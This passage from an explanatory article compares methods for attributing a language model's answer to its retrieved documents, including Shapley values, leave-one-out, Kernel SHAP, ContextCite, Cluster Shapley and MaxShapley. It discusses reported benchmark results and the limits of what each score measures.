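| Truncated sampling of orders | 100 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

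Choosing documents at random would give 0.35. With 100 sets, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite did about as well as the exact Shapley values while using a tenth of the runs. These results are good evidence that Shapley values are practical to estimate for ten documents and identify important groups better than leave-one-out does.

However, even the exact Shapley values missed about a fifth to a quarter of the documents in the most important groups. Because documents interact, ranking them by separate scores can't always find the most important group. With ten documents, removing each of the 45 pairs in turn finds the most important pair exactly.

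### Redundant, complementary and chained documents

Nematov and colleagues also created 20 questions for each of three situations, all about fictional places and people so that the models could not answer from memory. Each question came with two useful documents, followed by eight useless ones. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two useful documents.

In the first situation, the two documents gave the same information in different words. The document that came first received the higher score, and the scores switched when the order was reversed. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their printed example suggests another explanation. The question is about a traditional greeting, and the model's answer closely follows the wording of whichever document came first. That document made the exact words of the answer more likely, so its higher score may correctly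 identify it as the one whose wording the model used. Position would then have affected the model's choice of words, and the score would have reflected that choice.

In the second situation, each document gave a different part of the answer, and every method ranked both documents at the top. The printed example is a weak test, though, because the question asks which two functions a magical loom performs and the model answers only that it performs two, without naming either. Nematov and colleagues add that the scores alone can't distinguish complementary documents from duplicates. The runs for the exact calculation also give the interaction between the two documents, which can distinguish them.

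In the third situation, the model had to connect the documents, as with D and E in the question about the architect's birthplace. One example asks for the salary of the most popular actor on a planet. The first document names the actor, and the second gives that actor's salary. On all three models, every method scored the second document much higher than the first on average. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the first document.

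This conclusion depends on what the score should measure. If neither document on its own had made the answer more likely, the symmetry axiom would have required equal Shapley values. But the model's answer is a full sentence giving the actor's name and salary, and the second document contains almost the same sentence. If the value is the probability of the whole sentence, the second document should score higher, because it can make most of those words likely without the first. An investigator interested in the reasoning could test it better by asking the model for a short answer and comparing the interaction between the documents with their separate effects.

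### Grouping similar documents

Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the number of sets by grouping documents before calculating anything. Their Cluster Shapley method, mentioned earlier, works as follows:

1. Represent the meaning of each document as a list of numbers (an embedding).
2. Group documents so that no two in the same group are further apart than a chosen distance.
3. Join the documents in each group into one long document, and calculate exact Shapley values for the groups.
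4. Divide each group's value equally among its documents.

In one example, the method sorted eight reviews of a game controller into six groups, which cut the number of non-empty sets from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price without giving details had exact Shapley values of 0.59 and 0.53. The method put them in one group and gave each 0.58.

The researchers tested the method on 48 questions about 24 products. When few sets were evaluated, its average error was about 0.2, compared with more than 0.4 for Kernel SHAP and for sampling orders with or without truncation. The average Shapley value was 1.08, so an error of 0.2 is nearly a fifth of that. The method was no longer more accurate than the others above about 150 sets, by which point most groups contained only one review.

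Kernel SHAP looks worse here than in the tests by Nematov and colleagues, partly because the two studies test it for different purposes. An estimate can rank documents well while getting the amounts wrong, as in the example of the 22 runs, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan need the amounts because they want to pay authors. They also measure value by GPT-4o's ratings of new summaries on a scale from 0 to 10. Writing the summaries caused about 53% of the random variation in these ratings, and grading them caused the rest. The log-probability of a fixed answer avoids both kinds of noise, so the advantage may not be the same size with that measure.

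The test also counts any difference from the exact Shapley values as an error, even differences that keep copies from diluting the credit for the fact they share.

### Scoring support instead of removing documents

Another way to save runs is to use a measure of value that is cheaper to calculate. Chen and colleagues train a small network for this purpose. Patel and colleagues instead designed a formula whose Shapley values need no sampling. Their method, MaxShapley, has four steps:

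1. A language model divides the answer into key points.
2. The model scores how well each document supports each point.
3. The value of a set of documents for a point is the highest support score in the set, and its total value is a weighted sum over the points.
4. A short calculation gives each document's exact Shapley value for every point, and the method adds these up using the same weights.

Suppose the answer contains two points, that the bridge opened in 1931 and that it got a new deck in 1987. For the first point, A has a support score of 0.9 and A2 has 0.6. The two documents split the first 0.6 equally, getting 0.3 each. Only A supports the point beyond 0.6, so it also gets the remaining 0.3. This gives Shapley values of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for A2. If B has a support score of 1.0 for the second point and no other document supports it, B's Shapley value for that point is 1.0. Adding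 more documents that repeat the opening year would not change B's Shapley value, because the method values each point separately.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with GPT-4.1 nano on 295 questions from three datasets, with six documents per question. They measured agreement with human labels by the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents selected by both the method and the labels, divided by the number selected by either. On MuSiQUE, whose questions require two linked facts, MaxShapley scored 0.88 and used 5.4% as many tokens as an exact Shapley calculation based on regenerated answers. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar result.

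These savings come with a change in what the scores measure. MaxShapley never removes a document from the prompt of the model that wrote the answer, so its scores reflect how well each document supports the answer, as judged by a language model, not whether it caused the answer. It would give little or no credit to a document that the answering model misread, and could give full credit to one that the answering model never used. The human labels also marked which documents were relevant, not which ones caused the answer, so the test suits a measure of support.

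The formula also handles chains of documents poorly. It values a set by its best single document, so two documents together can't support a point more strongly than the better one does alone. If the answer is just "Dundee", neither D nor E fully supports it, and the formula can't account for the connection between them. It works better if the answer also names the architect, because the first step can then split the chain into two points.

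### When leave-one-out does as well

Leave-one-out is enough when the effects of documents are additive. It has no sampling error, and it measures more directly than Shapley values whether an answer would stay the same without a particular document.

Leave-one-out can also do well at finding small groups of documents. In tests by Nematov and colleagues on BioASQ, it scored 0.76 for pairs with both Mistral and Llama. Kernel SHAP scored 0.77 with 32 sets, and ContextCite scored 0.74 and 0.72, although both used about three times as many runs. For groups of four, leave-one-out fell to about 0.66, while Kernel SHAP stayed at about 0.75.

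With ten documents, it is therefore sensible to start with the 22 runs that give both the leave-one-out and the sufficiency scores. If documents interact only in pairs, the midpoint of a document's two scores is exactly its Shapley value, and the midpoints add up to the effect of the whole context. A clear mismatch shows that three or more documents interact. For the five copies of the opening year, the midpoints add up to 2.5, but the effect of the whole context is only 1. A mismatch like this justifies removing the suspected copies together or running the other 1,002 sets. A match is weaker evidence that documents interact only in pairs, because interactions among three or more can cancel out.
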